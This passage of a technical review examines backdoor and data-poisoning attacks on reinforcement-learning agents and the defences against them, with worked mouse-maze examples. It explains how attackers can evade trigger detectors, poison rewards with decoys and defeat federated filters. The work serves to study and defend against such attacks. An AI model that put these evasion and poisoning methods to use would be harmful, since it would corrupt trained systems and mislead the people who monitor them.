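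When an attack works through the learner's own update, a trust region offers little protection in states as rare as the triggered ones, because it limits only the average policy change across states. Training PPO and TRPO several times each, with the size of the policy change matched, would show whether they differ in vulnerability to these attacks.

SleeperNets' low score, after it reached 100% on six simulated tasks, is also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to the changing sensor readings. But under their threat model, the attacker also can't change the reward function, and SleeperNets depends on false rewards. If that rule applied to the earlier attacks too, the comparison didn't test SleeperNets as designed.

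### Detecting the trigger in use

Since returns don't reveal a backdoor, most defences look for signs that a trigger is active. Activation-based detection, which dates from 2024, monitors the policy network's activations for patterns that don't occur with clean inputs. It needs access to the network and to inputs known to be clean.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, June 2026) needs only the agent's observations and actions. It first records the agent in a clean environment and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty along with each prediction. The uncertainty is low for behaviour that resembles the recordings and higher for unfamiliar behaviour. During deployment, PolicyGuard computes the uncertainty at every step and flags any step where it is too high. The model takes complete episodes as input, so PolicyGuard fills in the rest of the current episode with the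 endings of recorded ones, which lets it raise an alarm before the episode is over.

Guo and Huang measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 against TrojDRL on three Atari games. STRIP, an older method that also needs the policy's action probabilities, scored higher there, at 0.900. In four two-player games, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent, PolicyGuard averaged 0.859.

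An AUROC of 0.86 still means many false alarms. Against Q-Incept, a 2025 attack, PolicyGuard caught 75% of the triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but it also flagged about 10% of normal steps. If a trigger appears on one step in 1,000, that is roughly 100 false alarms for each triggered step, so an operator could hardly stop the agent at every alarm.

Guo and Huang also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the detector and picks malicious actions close enough to normal ones to keep the uncertainty low. The backdoor began to work only when the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the training data, twice the usual rate for that kind of attack. At those levels, the agent played noticeably worse without the trigger, and the uncertainty still rose well above normal. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single evasion strategy in two of the two-player games. It doesn't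 show whether the detector would catch an adaptive attacker who alters the observations directly, as TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Daze do.

Defences that need a clean environment are harder to use against Daze, because the attack comes from the simulator. Rathbun and colleagues write that no existing defence applies directly to Daze, and that evasive triggers had already defeated two general-purpose defences, BIRD and state sanitisation. They recommend using simulators whose code the user can inspect. PolicyGuard's recordings covered 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each, or up to 4 million steps in total. The MuJoCo policies in the Daze experiments trained for 2 million steps, so a defender with a trusted simulator and enough time to make recordings on PolicyGuard's scale could train the policy there instead.

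## What guarantees can policy-gradient methods give under corruption?

A guarantee covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet known. For policy-gradient methods, the main guarantees come from Zhang and colleagues, who introduced FPG in 2021. They bound the gap between the learner's return and the best possible return when an attacker controls a fraction ε of the episodes. No algorithm can keep this gap below order ε. Plain NPG keeps it to order √ε if false rewards are bounded, and FPG keeps it to order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ if they are unbounded.

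### What the attacker may do

As before, the attacker knows the MDP, the algorithm and the history. It may falsify rewards and next states arbitrarily in at most a fraction ε of all training episodes, and it decides what to falsify at each time step, after seeing the learner's action and the true outcome.

Most earlier theory assumed a weaker attacker, who has to choose the false rewards or transitions before an episode begins. Choosing actions at random partly protects a learner from that attacker, but not from the one considered here, who sees what the learner does before choosing the corruption.

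In the theoretical version of NPG, each episode produces one data point for the regression. The learner runs its policy, stopping with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and uses the state and action where it stops as the input. It then continues from there under the same stopping rule and sums the rewards without discounting them. Random stopping has the same effect as discounting on average, so the sum is an unbiased estimate of the action value. In a corrupted episode, the attacker can dictate both the input and the estimate.

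### Why no algorithm can do better than order ε

The proof uses two environments that an attacker can make look alike. Suppose the mouse chooses between two doors, each leading either to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever or to an empty room. In both environments, the right door leads to the reward room half the time. The left door leads there with probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ in the first environment and $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ in the second. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ these are 49.5% and 50.5%, so the mouse should go right in the first environment and left in the second.

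Suppose the mouse is in the first environment. Whenever it goes left and is about to enter the empty room, the attacker redirects it to the reward room with probability $2\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 2%. The left door now leads to the reward 50.5% of the time, exactly as in the second environment. Even if the mouse always goes left, the attacker only needs to interfere in about 1% of episodes.

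The number of interventions varies by chance, so the attacker's budget is enough in only about half of training runs. Let $x$ be the probability that the learner settles on the left door when that door appears to give a reward 50.5% of the time. In the second environment, the learner is wrong with probability $1-x$. In the first, it is wrong with probability at least $x-\tfrac12$, even if it always chooses correctly when the attacker runs out of budget. These probabilities sum to at least $\tfrac12$, so in at least one of the environments the learner is wrong with probability at least $\tfrac14$.

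Choosing the wrong door loses $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$, ignoring one step of discounting. At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.5 out of a possible 100. More data wouldn't help, because the amount of corruption allowed grows with the number of episodes. The constant assumes that the learner always chooses the same door. A learner that chooses each door half the time loses 0.25 in either environment, which is still proportional to ε.

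### Why plain NPG tolerates bounded false rewards

For the upper bounds, Zhang and colleagues assume that a vector of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$, of length at most 1, describes each pair of state and action. The value of each action is linear in these features, $Q^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top w^\pi$, with a weight vector no longer than $W$. The policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi(s,a)}$, so an NPG update changes it to

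$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi(a|s)\,e^{\eta\,\hat w^\top\phi(s,a)} .$$

In each state, this rule multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's estimated value. It is also a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs may change between rounds. After $K$ rounds, its average payoff falls short of the best fixed option's by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, even if an opponent sets the payoffs.

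In NPG, however, the payoffs are fitted values, which may be wrong. If $e_k$ is the expected squared error of the fit in update $k$, the NPG regret lemma bounds the average gap over training:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\big(V^*-V^{(k)}\big)\;\le\;\frac{W}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal A|}{K}}\;+\;\frac1K\sum_{k}\sqrt{\frac{4\,|\mathcal A|\,c_\nu\,e_k}{(1-\gamma)^3}} .$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $V^*$ is the best possible return. The first term shrinks with more updates, and the second comes from errors in the fit. The learner measures these errors on its own data, but they matter in the states that the best policy visits. The coverage ratio $c_\nu$, which the paper calls κ, accounts for that mismatch.

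We still need to bound $e_k$ when a share $\varepsilon_k$ of the batch is corrupted. If returns are at most $H$, the gradient of each record's squared error with respect to $w$ has length at most $2(W+H)$. Replacing a share $\varepsilon_k$ of the records therefore moves the average gradient by at most $4(W+H)\varepsilon_k$.

At the corrupted solution, no permitted move reduces the error on the corrupted data. So no permitted move reduces the true error faster than the gradient's shift allows. The squared error is convex, and the best vector lies at most $2W$ away, so the corrupted fit can't be much worse than the best one. Up to a term that shrinks as the batch grows, Zhang and colleagues get

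$$e_k\;\le\;4\,(W^2+WH)\,\varepsilon_k .$$

(The argument needs the clean returns to be bounded as well, since replacing a record also removes its true value.) The regret lemma takes the square root of this error, so the final gap is of order √ε:

$$V^*-V^{\hat\pi}\;\lesssim\;W\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,c_\nu\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^3}} .$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants, logarithms and the error that more training would remove. The learner doesn't need to know ε to get this result.

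For a fixed overall corruption rate ε, the average of $\sqrt{\varepsilon_k}$ is largest when the attacker corrupts the same share of every batch. At ε = 0.01, the average is 0.1 if the corruption is spread evenly, but 0.01 if the attacker fills 1% of the batches with false records. According to this bound, an attacker limited to small false rewards does best by spreading them evenly across batches.

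### How SEVER finds false records

The gradient argument fails if one false return can be arbitrarily large. FPG therefore runs the regression through the SEVER filter. In the theoretical version, the filter repeats these steps:

1. Fit the regression to all records still in the batch.
2. Compute each record's gradient, which is its pull on the fitted vector, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most.
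4. Score each record by the square of its centred gradient along that direction.
5. Stop if the average score is below a threshold. Otherwise draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, remove every record at or above it, and start again.

Take the mouse's batch of 20 episodes in the original maze, with one left-going episode flipped at $m = 64$. The first fit gives a slope of −51.5 instead of 7, and the scores are:

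| Records | Recorded return | Centred gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine true left-going episodes | 9 | −34.75 | 1,208 |
| One false left-going episode | −576 | 550.25 | 302,775 |
| Ten right-going episodes | 2 | −23.75 | 564 |

SEVER always removes the false record, because the cut-off can't be above the highest score. It also removes the true left-going records only if the cut-off is below 1,208, which has a probability of 0.4%. Without the false record, the slope is 6.4, and the average score drops from about 16,000 to 30. SEVER then stops if its threshold is between those two averages. If the threshold were below 30, SEVER would start removing true episodes.

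The mouse has only one parameter, so there is nothing to choose in the third step, but that step matters a great deal with thousands of parameters. Small random errors in many coordinates add up, so even ordinary noisy records can have long gradients. A false record can have a gradient of normal length with no unusual coordinate. But if many false records shift the fit in the same direction, their gradients stand out along that direction, because the gradients of true records mostly cancel there.

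The random cut-off makes a record's chance of removal proportional to its score. Zhang and colleagues show that whenever the average score is above the threshold, the false records account for at least half of the total score. Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many false records as true ones. With 1% corruption, there is at least a 90% chance that SEVER discards no more than 11% of the batch.

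### Where the fourth root comes from

Some false records may survive, but only if the average score stays low. Suppose the threshold allows an average squared deviation of 1, and 1% of the remaining records are false. If they all deviate by 10 in the same direction, they contribute $0.01\times 10^2 = 1$ to that average and shift the average gradient by $0.01\times10 = 0.1$. If they deviated by 100, their contribution would be 100, which is above the threshold, so SEVER would continue filtering.

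In general, surviving false records can shift the gradient by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_k}$. With bounded rewards, the shift was proportional to $\varepsilon_k$. The rest of the argument is the same. The squared error of the fit is proportional to the shift, and the regret lemma takes another square root, which gives

$$V^*-V^{\hat\pi}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,c_\nu\,(W^2+\sigma W)}{(1-\gamma)^4}}\;\varepsilon^{1/4},$$

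where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the clean rewards. The size of the false rewards appears nowhere in this bound.

SEVER works only if the corrupted share of a batch is below a constant, which the proof requires to be at most 1/16. An attacker who controls 1% of all episodes could therefore exceed that limit in 16% or more of the batches by concentrating them there. The proof counts those updates as complete failures. Their number is proportional to ε, so they don't change the order of the bound, but losing about a sixth of all updates this way is still significant.

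### What the bounds amount to at 1% corruption

With γ = 0.99 and average rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100. The table uses ε = 0.01 and leaves out constants and logarithms. The third column also includes the powers of $1-\gamma$, with all other factors set to 1. The last column assumes two actions, perfect coverage ($c_\nu = 1$), $W = 100$ and no reward noise.

| Result | Power of ε alone | With discounting | With two actions and $W = 100$ |
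|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, any algorithm | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| NPG, bounded false rewards | 0.1 | 100 | 14,142 |
| FPG, unbounded false rewards | 0.32 | 3,162 | 447,214 |

The last column is the more realistic one. Features have length at most 1, so representing an action value of 100 requires $W$ to be at least 100. Both upper bounds are then far above the largest possible return, so they don't rule out any policy, even one that earns nothing. The NPG bound drops below 100 only if the attacker controls fewer than one episode in two million. For the FPG bound, the threshold is about one in 40 million billion.

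The guarantee is still uninformative with a shorter horizon. At γ = 0.5 and $W = 2$, the NPG bound is 0.8 without the constants in the proof, but including them raises it to at least 3.2, which exceeds the largest return of 2.

The data requirements are similarly large. The settings in the NPG proof use 1.4 million updates, each with more than $10^{19}$ episodes, to reduce the errors unrelated to corruption to about 10 out of 100.

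The bounds are still useful for comparing how different quantities affect the loss. An attacker who raises the flip multiplier from 100 to a million doesn't change FPG's bound, while ordinary NPG has no comparable bound when false rewards are unbounded. The number of features doesn't appear in either main upper bound, so adding features need not make the guarantee worse. Cutting the corruption level ε by a factor of 16 reduces the NPG bound to a quarter and the FPG bound to a half.

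These guarantees can't be used to predict how well a learner will do with 1% corruption, and they are hard to confirm by experiment. Zhang and colleagues regard TRPO's resistance to small flip multipliers on Humanoid as verifying the NPG theorem. But at their discount factor of 0.995, the theorem is consistent with any result, and the reward-flip arithmetic already explains TRPO's resistance.

### What the proofs assume

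Action values must be linear in the features for every policy, not only the best one. This is exactly true in linear MDPs and in small environments where each state-action pair has its own feature. For these small environments, Zhang and colleagues also prove a version of the NPG bound without $W$, proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^5}$. This expression equals 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so removing $W$ doesn't help much.

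The number of actions must be finite, and it should be small because both bounds grow with its square root. The bounds don't apply to a robot that sets continuous torques, since it has infinitely many actions. Zhang and colleagues say that their MuJoCo tasks satisfy neither the finite-action assumption nor linearity.

The learner must also be able to start its episodes in a good range of states, which is the assumption behind $c_\nu$. In a small environment with separate features, $c_\nu$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the learner starts there. If the best policy spends half its time in a state where only one episode in 1,000 begins, $c_\nu$ is at least 500, and the bounds are 22 times larger than with perfect coverage. A walking robot that always starts from a standstill has the same problem, since the best policy spends most of its time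 in mid-stride.

The bounds also apply to the expected return of a policy picked at random from the learner's $K$ policies when training ends. Users normally keep the last policy or the one with the best recorded return instead. The last policy could be much worse than the average, and an attacker can falsify recorded returns.

### The cost of exploration

Zhang and colleagues' second algorithm, a robust version of Policy Cover-Policy Gradient (PC-PG), explores instead of relying on a good starting distribution. PC-PG keeps a collection of its past policies, uses them to reach a range of starting situations, and adds a bonus reward for features those policies have seldom visited. The robust version's gap is of order $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$.

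The exponent comes from balancing two errors. To get within $g$ of the best return, PC-PG needs a collection of about $1/g^3$ policies. The damage from corruption grows with the square of that number, so it is proportional to $\varepsilon/g^6$. Reducing $g$ therefore lowers the first error but increases the damage from corruption. The two are equal when $g^7=\varepsilon$, so the learner has to know $\varepsilon$ to choose $g$, unlike in the results for NPG and FPG.

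At ε = 0.01, $\varepsilon^{1/7}$ is 0.52. The bound multiplies this by $d^2$, and the product exceeds 1 once $d$ passes $\varepsilon^{-1/14}$, or about 1.4, so the bound is vacuous with two features. With ten features, ε would have to be below $10^{-14}$ to keep the product below 1. Constants and powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ raise the bound further. Zhang and colleagues, however, write that the bound becomes vacuous once $d$ reaches the order of $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, or about 22 features at ε = 0.01.

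The result also covers less than the FPG theorem. The algorithm uses SEVER for its regression, but the proof uses the error bound for ordinary regression, which assumes that false rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee therefore does not cover unbounded false rewards.

### A fixed share or a vanishing one

A guarantee for a fixed ε allows the number of corrupted episodes to grow in proportion to the total number of training episodes. Many earlier methods tolerate only slower growth. Zhang and colleagues found one previous paper, by Thodoris Lykouris and colleagues (2019), that covered adversarial changes to both rewards and transitions. If $B$ of $N$ episodes are corrupt, that paper's method has total regret at most of order $B\sqrt N$ in small environments and $B^2\sqrt N$ in linear MDPs.

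Ignoring constants, the bound for small environments is useful over a million episodes only if $B$ is below 1,000, or 0.1% of the total. In linear MDPs, $B$ must be below about 32, or 0.003%. The tolerable share shrinks as training gets longer. With 100 million episodes, it is 0.01% in small environments and 0.0001% in linear MDPs.

How much protection the regret bound from Lykouris and colleagues offers depends on the threat. If an attacker gains access once and corrupts 20 episodes, their share of all episodes shrinks towards zero as training continues, and so does the regret per episode. If one in 100 users of a recommendation system is malicious, more training brings more malicious users, and the bound offers no protection. Lykouris and colleagues also assume that the attacker must choose the corruption before each episode begins. But their method does its own exploration, whereas NPG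 and FPG rely on good starting situations.

No efficient method is likely to handle corruption of both rewards and transitions in every episode. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2013 result that this problem is at least as hard as stochastic parity, which researchers believe has no efficient solution.

### What is possible when only rewards are false

More recent theory gives sharper results for an easier problem, estimating values when only the rewards can be corrupted. In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) study a learner that evaluates one fixed policy. At each step, the attacker sets the observed reward with probability $q$. (They call this probability ε, but it is a share of steps, not episodes.) Unlike the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work, this one can't choose which steps to corrupt.

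The standard method for the problem is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts its value estimates after each step using the same residual $\delta_t$ as generalized advantage estimation. Its final estimate is linear in the average rewards, so the attacker can move it to any value. In a task with one state, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the true value is 10. If $q$ is 0.001, false rewards of −999 bring the average reward, and therefore the estimate, to zero.

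Maity and Mitra's Robust-TD replaces the raw rewards with a median of means. It multiplies each past reward by the features of the state where it occurred, and keeps only products far enough apart in time to be nearly independent. It then divides these products into small groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. It also rejects the median if it is implausibly large.

With $q = 0.01$ and plenty of data, each group contains about eight records, so there are about 12 times as many groups as false records. At least 11 in 12 groups are therefore clean, and the median stays within the range of their averages. But the average of eight noisy rewards still has about a third of the noise of a single reward. Smaller $q$ allows larger groups, so this noise shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt q$. Robust-TD's error is also of order $\sqrt q$, apart from a term that vanishes with more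 data. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can do better than order $\sqrt q$ when rewards are noisy.

Their second paper extends this to learning the best action values. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, store the observed rewards for each pair of state and action. Half of them set an upper and a lower cut-off, and the learner averages the other half after leaving out values beyond the cut-offs. With $\mu_{\min}$ the share of steps that the least-visited pair receives, the lasting error is at most of order

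$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt q}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)},$$

where σ here bounds both the size of the average rewards and their noise. The lower bound is of order $\sigma\sqrt q/(1-\gamma)$, with σ measuring only the noise. The two agree in $q$ and γ but not in $\mu_{\min}$. With 1,000 equally common pairs, that factor is 1,000, so near-optimal is a fair description of the rate rather than the size of the error.

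The effect of corruption depends on whether the clean rewards are noisy. If a given action in a given state always gives the same clean reward, the median of the rewards recorded for that pair is the true reward as long as fewer than half of them are false. With enough data, the corruption then causes no lasting error. A learner with noiseless rewards could use this median in the mouse's maze, but only if the attacker does not alter the recorded states and actions.

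Neither paper analyses an on-policy learner that improves its policy. In both, a fixed policy collects the data, so false rewards can't change which data it collects next. Robust-TD might still help protect the value network in PPO or TRPO, but it relies on a long record of data from one policy, and these algorithms change their policy after every batch.

### How much of the gap remains

The lower bound for noisy rewards is also relevant to policy gradients. Suppose the mouse's left door gives a single reward of 10 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.1. The right door always gives 0.05, so the left door is better on average. An attacker with ε = 0.01 can replace nearly every 10 with a zero. The mouse then can't distinguish this environment from one where the left door never gives a reward and the right door is better.

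Choosing the wrong door lowers expected reward by 0.05 in either environment. For rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, the loss is $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon/2$. If the doors instead led to a single reward of 1 or nothing, the loss in the earlier construction would be $\varepsilon/2$, or 0.005. Zhang and colleagues' theorem for FPG allows clean rewards as noisy as those in these two environments, so its $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ dependence should be compared with $\sqrt\varepsilon$, not $\varepsilon$.

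With rewards between 0 and 1 throughout, NPG achieves an upper bound of √ε, and the lower bound is ε. With noisy, unbounded rewards, FPG achieves an upper bound of $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and the lower bound is √ε. In both cases, the upper bound is the square root of the lower bound.

This difference comes from the step from gradient error to squared error, where the convexity argument gives a squared error proportional to the gradient error. If the data covered every direction in feature space, the squared error would be at most the squared gradient error divided by $4\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$. The rates would then improve to ε for NPG and √ε for FPG. But with features of length at most 1, $\lambda_{\min}$ can't exceed $1/d$, so the gap would grow at least with $\sqrt d$ and lose the independence from dimension that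 Zhang and colleagues emphasise.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues listed two related problems as open: finding the best possible rate, and achieving a dimension-free guarantee without a good starting distribution. There is little sign of progress on either for policy gradients. Maity and Mitra's 2025 review of related work cites only the study by Zhang and colleagues on outlier-robust policy gradients. The later papers on corrupted episodes that they cite in 2026 use optimistic estimates or eliminate actions instead of using policy gradients. Their list of future work includes corrupted transitions and function approximation, which the FPG theorem already covers, though at a weaker rate.

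## What other defences exist, and what do they assume?

FPG assumes little about the attacker beyond an upper limit on the share of false data. Other defences require more, such as other learners to compare with or knowledge of how the attacker picks the false rewards. But some can handle corruption that a filter for unusual records would miss, such as a false reward function that applies at every step.

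### Working backwards from the poisoned rewards

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker solves the problem set out by Rakhsha and colleagues, making the smallest change to the rewards (in Euclidean distance) that gives the target policy a margin of κ over neighbouring policies. The defender knows the transition probabilities but sees only the false reward function $\hat R$. It can find the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ because that is the best policy under $\hat R$.

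An attacker who changes no more than necessary pushes each troublesome neighbour exactly κ below the target and then stops. The defender can therefore look for neighbours that sit exactly at the margin. Let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The true rewards must then have the form

$$R = \hat R + \sum_{j}\alpha_j\left(\psi^{\,j}-\psi^{\pi^\dagger}\right),\qquad \alpha_j\ge 0,$$

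where $j$ runs over the neighbours at the margin. Each $\alpha_j$ measures how hard the attacker had to push, and the defender doesn't know these numbers.

In the one-state task, the true rewards are 0.5 for the target action and 0.6 for the alternative. With a margin of 0.1, the smallest change moves each reward by 0.1, giving 0.6 for the target and 0.5 for the alternative. The defender concludes that the true rewards are $0.6-\alpha$ and $0.5+\alpha$ for some $\alpha\ge0$. If it chooses the target with probability $x$, its true expected reward is

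$$x(0.6-\alpha)+(1-x)(0.5+\alpha)=0.5+0.1x+\alpha(1-2x).$$

If $x$ is above one half, a large enough α makes the defender's reward arbitrarily low. If $x$ is one half or below, α cannot lower the reward, so the worst case is $0.5+0.1x$. The best choice, $x=0.5$, earns 0.55 whatever α is. The defender recovers half of what it lost to the attack, without learning the true rewards.

For larger tasks, the defender solves a linear program that maximises the score under the false rewards, subject to $\langle\psi^{\,j}-\psi^{\pi^\dagger},\psi\rangle\ge0$ for every neighbour at the margin. The resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the false ones, so the defender can calculate a guaranteed minimum for its true score from the data it has.

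A guaranteed minimum doesn't ensure that the defence beats doing nothing. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defence reduces the loss by about half when actions barely affect which states come next and the defended and target policies score similarly under the false rewards. But they also give a condition under which some possible true rewards make the defended policy worse than the target policy by any chosen amount.

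In their four-state test, the target policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. (The caption gives −0.42 as the score under the false rewards, but the comparison only makes sense if it is the score under the true ones.) In their tests with nine and 18 states, the defended policy clearly improved on the target policy as long as the defender's assumed margin was large enough.

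### An attacker who changes more than necessary

The defender usually doesn't know κ and has to assume an upper limit. Suppose it assumes at most 0.2, and the attacker uses 0.3. The false rewards become 0.7 and 0.4. No attack within the assumed limit would leave a gap of 0.3, so the defender decides the rewards are genuine and adopts the target policy. The defence has no effect, although the attacker has to change each reward by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

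A very high limit avoids this but causes false alarms. If 0.6 and 0.5 were the true rewards, the defender would still randomise and earn 0.55 instead of 0.6, because it can't tell from the rewards whether they have been corrupted.

An attacker who knows the defence can also turn it against the learner. Add a third action to the task, with a true reward of zero. The smallest attack leaves it alone, but a more wasteful one raises its reward until it sits at the margin too:

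| | True reward | Smallest attack | Attack with a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target action | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Good alternative | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad alternative | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| What the defender truly earns | | 0.55 | 0.37 |

With the decoy, the defender chooses each action a third of the time. It earns less than the 0.5 it would have earned by obeying the attacker, so the guarantee that it will earn at least 0.53 fails.

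The defender does even worse if the attacker sets the decoy's reward to 0.501. Only the decoy then has the smallest gap, so the defender divides its choices between the target and the decoy and earns 0.25. By default, the program detects ties only to within 0.0001. Banihashem and colleagues found that random noise added after the attack weakened the defence because of this narrow tolerance. A wider tolerance helped with noise but could lower the score when there was none. They leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

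The assumption about the smallest change also does not fit attacks on training well, because penalising only the alternatives requires less total corruption over a long run. This does no harm in the two-action task, where the defender still plays each action half the time. Playing both actions even increases the corruption the attack needs, because the attacker has to keep penalising the alternative for as long as training lasts.

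An on-policy learner such as PPO can't use this defence as it stands, because the defence is a planning method that needs the whole reward function and a table of transition probabilities. PPO has only a batch of samples and a neural network.

### Comparing several learners

One defence compares a learner's gradient with gradients from uncorrupted learners. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduces FedPG-BR, in which $n$ learners train one shared policy. In each round, a server sends the policy to the learners, and each learner runs a batch of $B$ episodes in its own copy of the environment and sends back a gradient. The method assumes that fewer than half of the learners are faulty or hostile, but allows those learners to send any vector.

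The server filters the gradients as follows:

1. Mark as a candidate every gradient that lies within a chosen radius of more than half of all the gradients.
2. Average the candidates, and pick the candidate nearest to that average.
3. Keep every gradient within the same radius of the one picked, and average those.

The radius is based on σ, a bound on the distance between any single episode's gradient and the true gradient. Averages over a batch of $B$ episodes lie much closer together, so the server first tries a radius of $2\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$, where $V=2\log(2n/\zeta)$ and ζ is the accepted chance of rejecting an honest gradient. If that keeps too few gradients, the server uses $2\sigma$ instead.

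Suppose five learners train the mouse, which goes each way half the time. They use raw returns, so a left-going episode contributes +4.5 to the gradient and a right-going one −1. The true gradient is 1.75 and σ is 2.75. With 20 episodes each, the three honest learners might send 1.48, 1.75 and 2.30, while the two hostile ones each send −50. The plain average would be −18.9. But neither hostile gradient is within the radius, about 5.1, of more than half the group, so the server discards both and averages the rest to get 1.84.

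Hostile learners who know the filter would instead send −3.5, which is close enough to the lowest honest gradient to pass. The average then becomes −0.3, so the mouse learns to go right. With 2,000 episodes per learner, the radius shrinks to about 0.6, and the two hostile learners can lower the average only to roughly 1.5.

Larger batches help in FedPG-BR, whereas more data couldn't remove the effect of a fixed contaminated fraction in the setting of Zhang and colleagues. In FedPG-BR, false data comes only from the hostile learners. The honest learners' batches are completely clean, so their gradients become more similar as the batches grow, and a hostile gradient must be closer to them to go undetected. A single learner can't get this protection by splitting its own batch into ten parts, because an attacker who controls ten episodes can put one in each part.

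With $b$ the share of hostile learners, and leaving out constants, Fan and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of the gradient after enough rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nB}+\frac{b^2\sigma^2V}{B}.$$

With the constants included, if three of ten learners are hostile, the second term is over 200 times the first for batches of 20 episodes or more. A small gradient also means only that the policy has stopped improving, which can happen even when the policy is poor.

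The HalfCheetah experiments with FedPG-BR used ten learners, three of them bad, and 10 random seeds. The bad learners sent random vectors, took random actions, or sent the true gradient multiplied by −2.5. Averaging without a filter did worse than a single learner alone in all three cases, and random actions prevented learning altogether. The reward-flip arithmetic also explains the result for reversed gradients, because seven true gradients and three multiplied by −2.5 average to −0.05 times the true one. FedPG-BR did about as well with three bad learners as it did when all ten were good.

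In a further test, three colluding learners estimated the honest gradient and its spread, then shifted their own gradients by three times that spread. FedPG-BR did only slightly worse. This is a useful check, but the shift in the published formula isn't aimed against the direction of improvement. The test would be harder if it were, as in the mouse example.

The server must be trustworthy, and it needs a clean environment because it runs its own episodes between rounds. If the learners share a corrupted simulator or reward function, their gradients agree with one another, so the filter removes none of them.

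### Smaller steps where the gradient is noisy

UA-TRPO, the uncertainty-aware version of TRPO that Queeney and colleagues developed, was designed for small batches and not for attackers. It replaces the matrix $F$ in TRPO's constraint with

$$M = F + c\,R_n^2\,\Sigma .$$

The covariance matrix Σ measures how much the gradient varies from sample to sample in each direction. $R_n^2$ is roughly the number of policy parameters divided by the number of samples, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The learner takes shorter steps in directions where the gradient varies more between samples.

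A huge false reward also makes the samples differ more from one another. The table shows the mouse's batch of 20 episodes again, with one left-going episode flipped, using both methods' published settings. UA-TRPO's settings suit networks with thousands of parameters, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

| Batch | Goes left after TRPO update | Goes left after UA-TRPO update |
|---|---|---|
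| Clean | 57% | 62% |
| One flip, $m = 7$ | 43% | 38% |
| One flip, $m = 64$ | 43% | 45% |
| One flip, $m = 1{,}000$ | 43% | 50% |

An attacker who makes the flip larger than necessary mainly stops the learner from moving. At $m=7$, just enough to reverse the gradient, the variance is still small and the mouse takes almost a full step in the wrong direction. Many small false rewards that all push in the same direction would hardly raise the variance.

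Queeney and colleagues tested robustness by adding noise to the gradient. The noise in each coordinate opposed the estimated gradient and was one standard error in size, so any coordinate smaller than its own standard error changed sign. They updated the policy every 1,000 steps for a million steps, on four MuJoCo tasks with 50 random seeds. UA-TRPO's average performance was 98% higher than TRPO's on HalfCheetah and 66% higher on Walker2d. It was also significantly higher on Hopper, but not on Swimmer.

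This noise is adversarial in direction but no larger than ordinary sampling error, and it perturbs the finished estimate rather than the data. An attacker who falsifies rewards isn't limited to one standard error and also changes Σ and the value network. The test shows that UA-TRPO handles a very unlucky batch better, but it provides little evidence about an episode flipped at $m=64$.

UA-TRPO also limits updates to directions in which the batch contains information about the KL divergence. With 1,000 steps per batch, almost 40% of TRPO's proposed updates were at least twice as large as intended before the line search shortened them. The trust-region limit is therefore less reliable in small batches, even without an attacker.

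### Practising against attackers

Adversarial training exposes a learner to attacks in advance. Sasnauskas and colleagues apply it in AT-DPT to their in-context learner, a transformer that predicts the best next action. In each round, 200 tasks run in parallel, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to lower the transformer's true reward by falsifying the record it reads, and the transformer learns to predict the right action from that record. An oracle supplies the right actions, so the method assumes that the solution to every training task is already known.

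In the first tests, each method chose among five actions with noisy rewards, 40% of which the attacker controlled. Over 500 steps, AT-DPT's regret was 24, against 64 for the same transformer without adversarial training and 86 for a method designed to resist corruption. With clean rewards, AT-DPT did slightly worse than the version without adversarial training, with regret of 13.0 against 11.5.

The transformer's protection depends heavily on the attackers it was trained against. When a new attacker could adapt to the transformer's past choices, regret rose from 23 to 88. Training against adaptive attackers reduced regret to 37.

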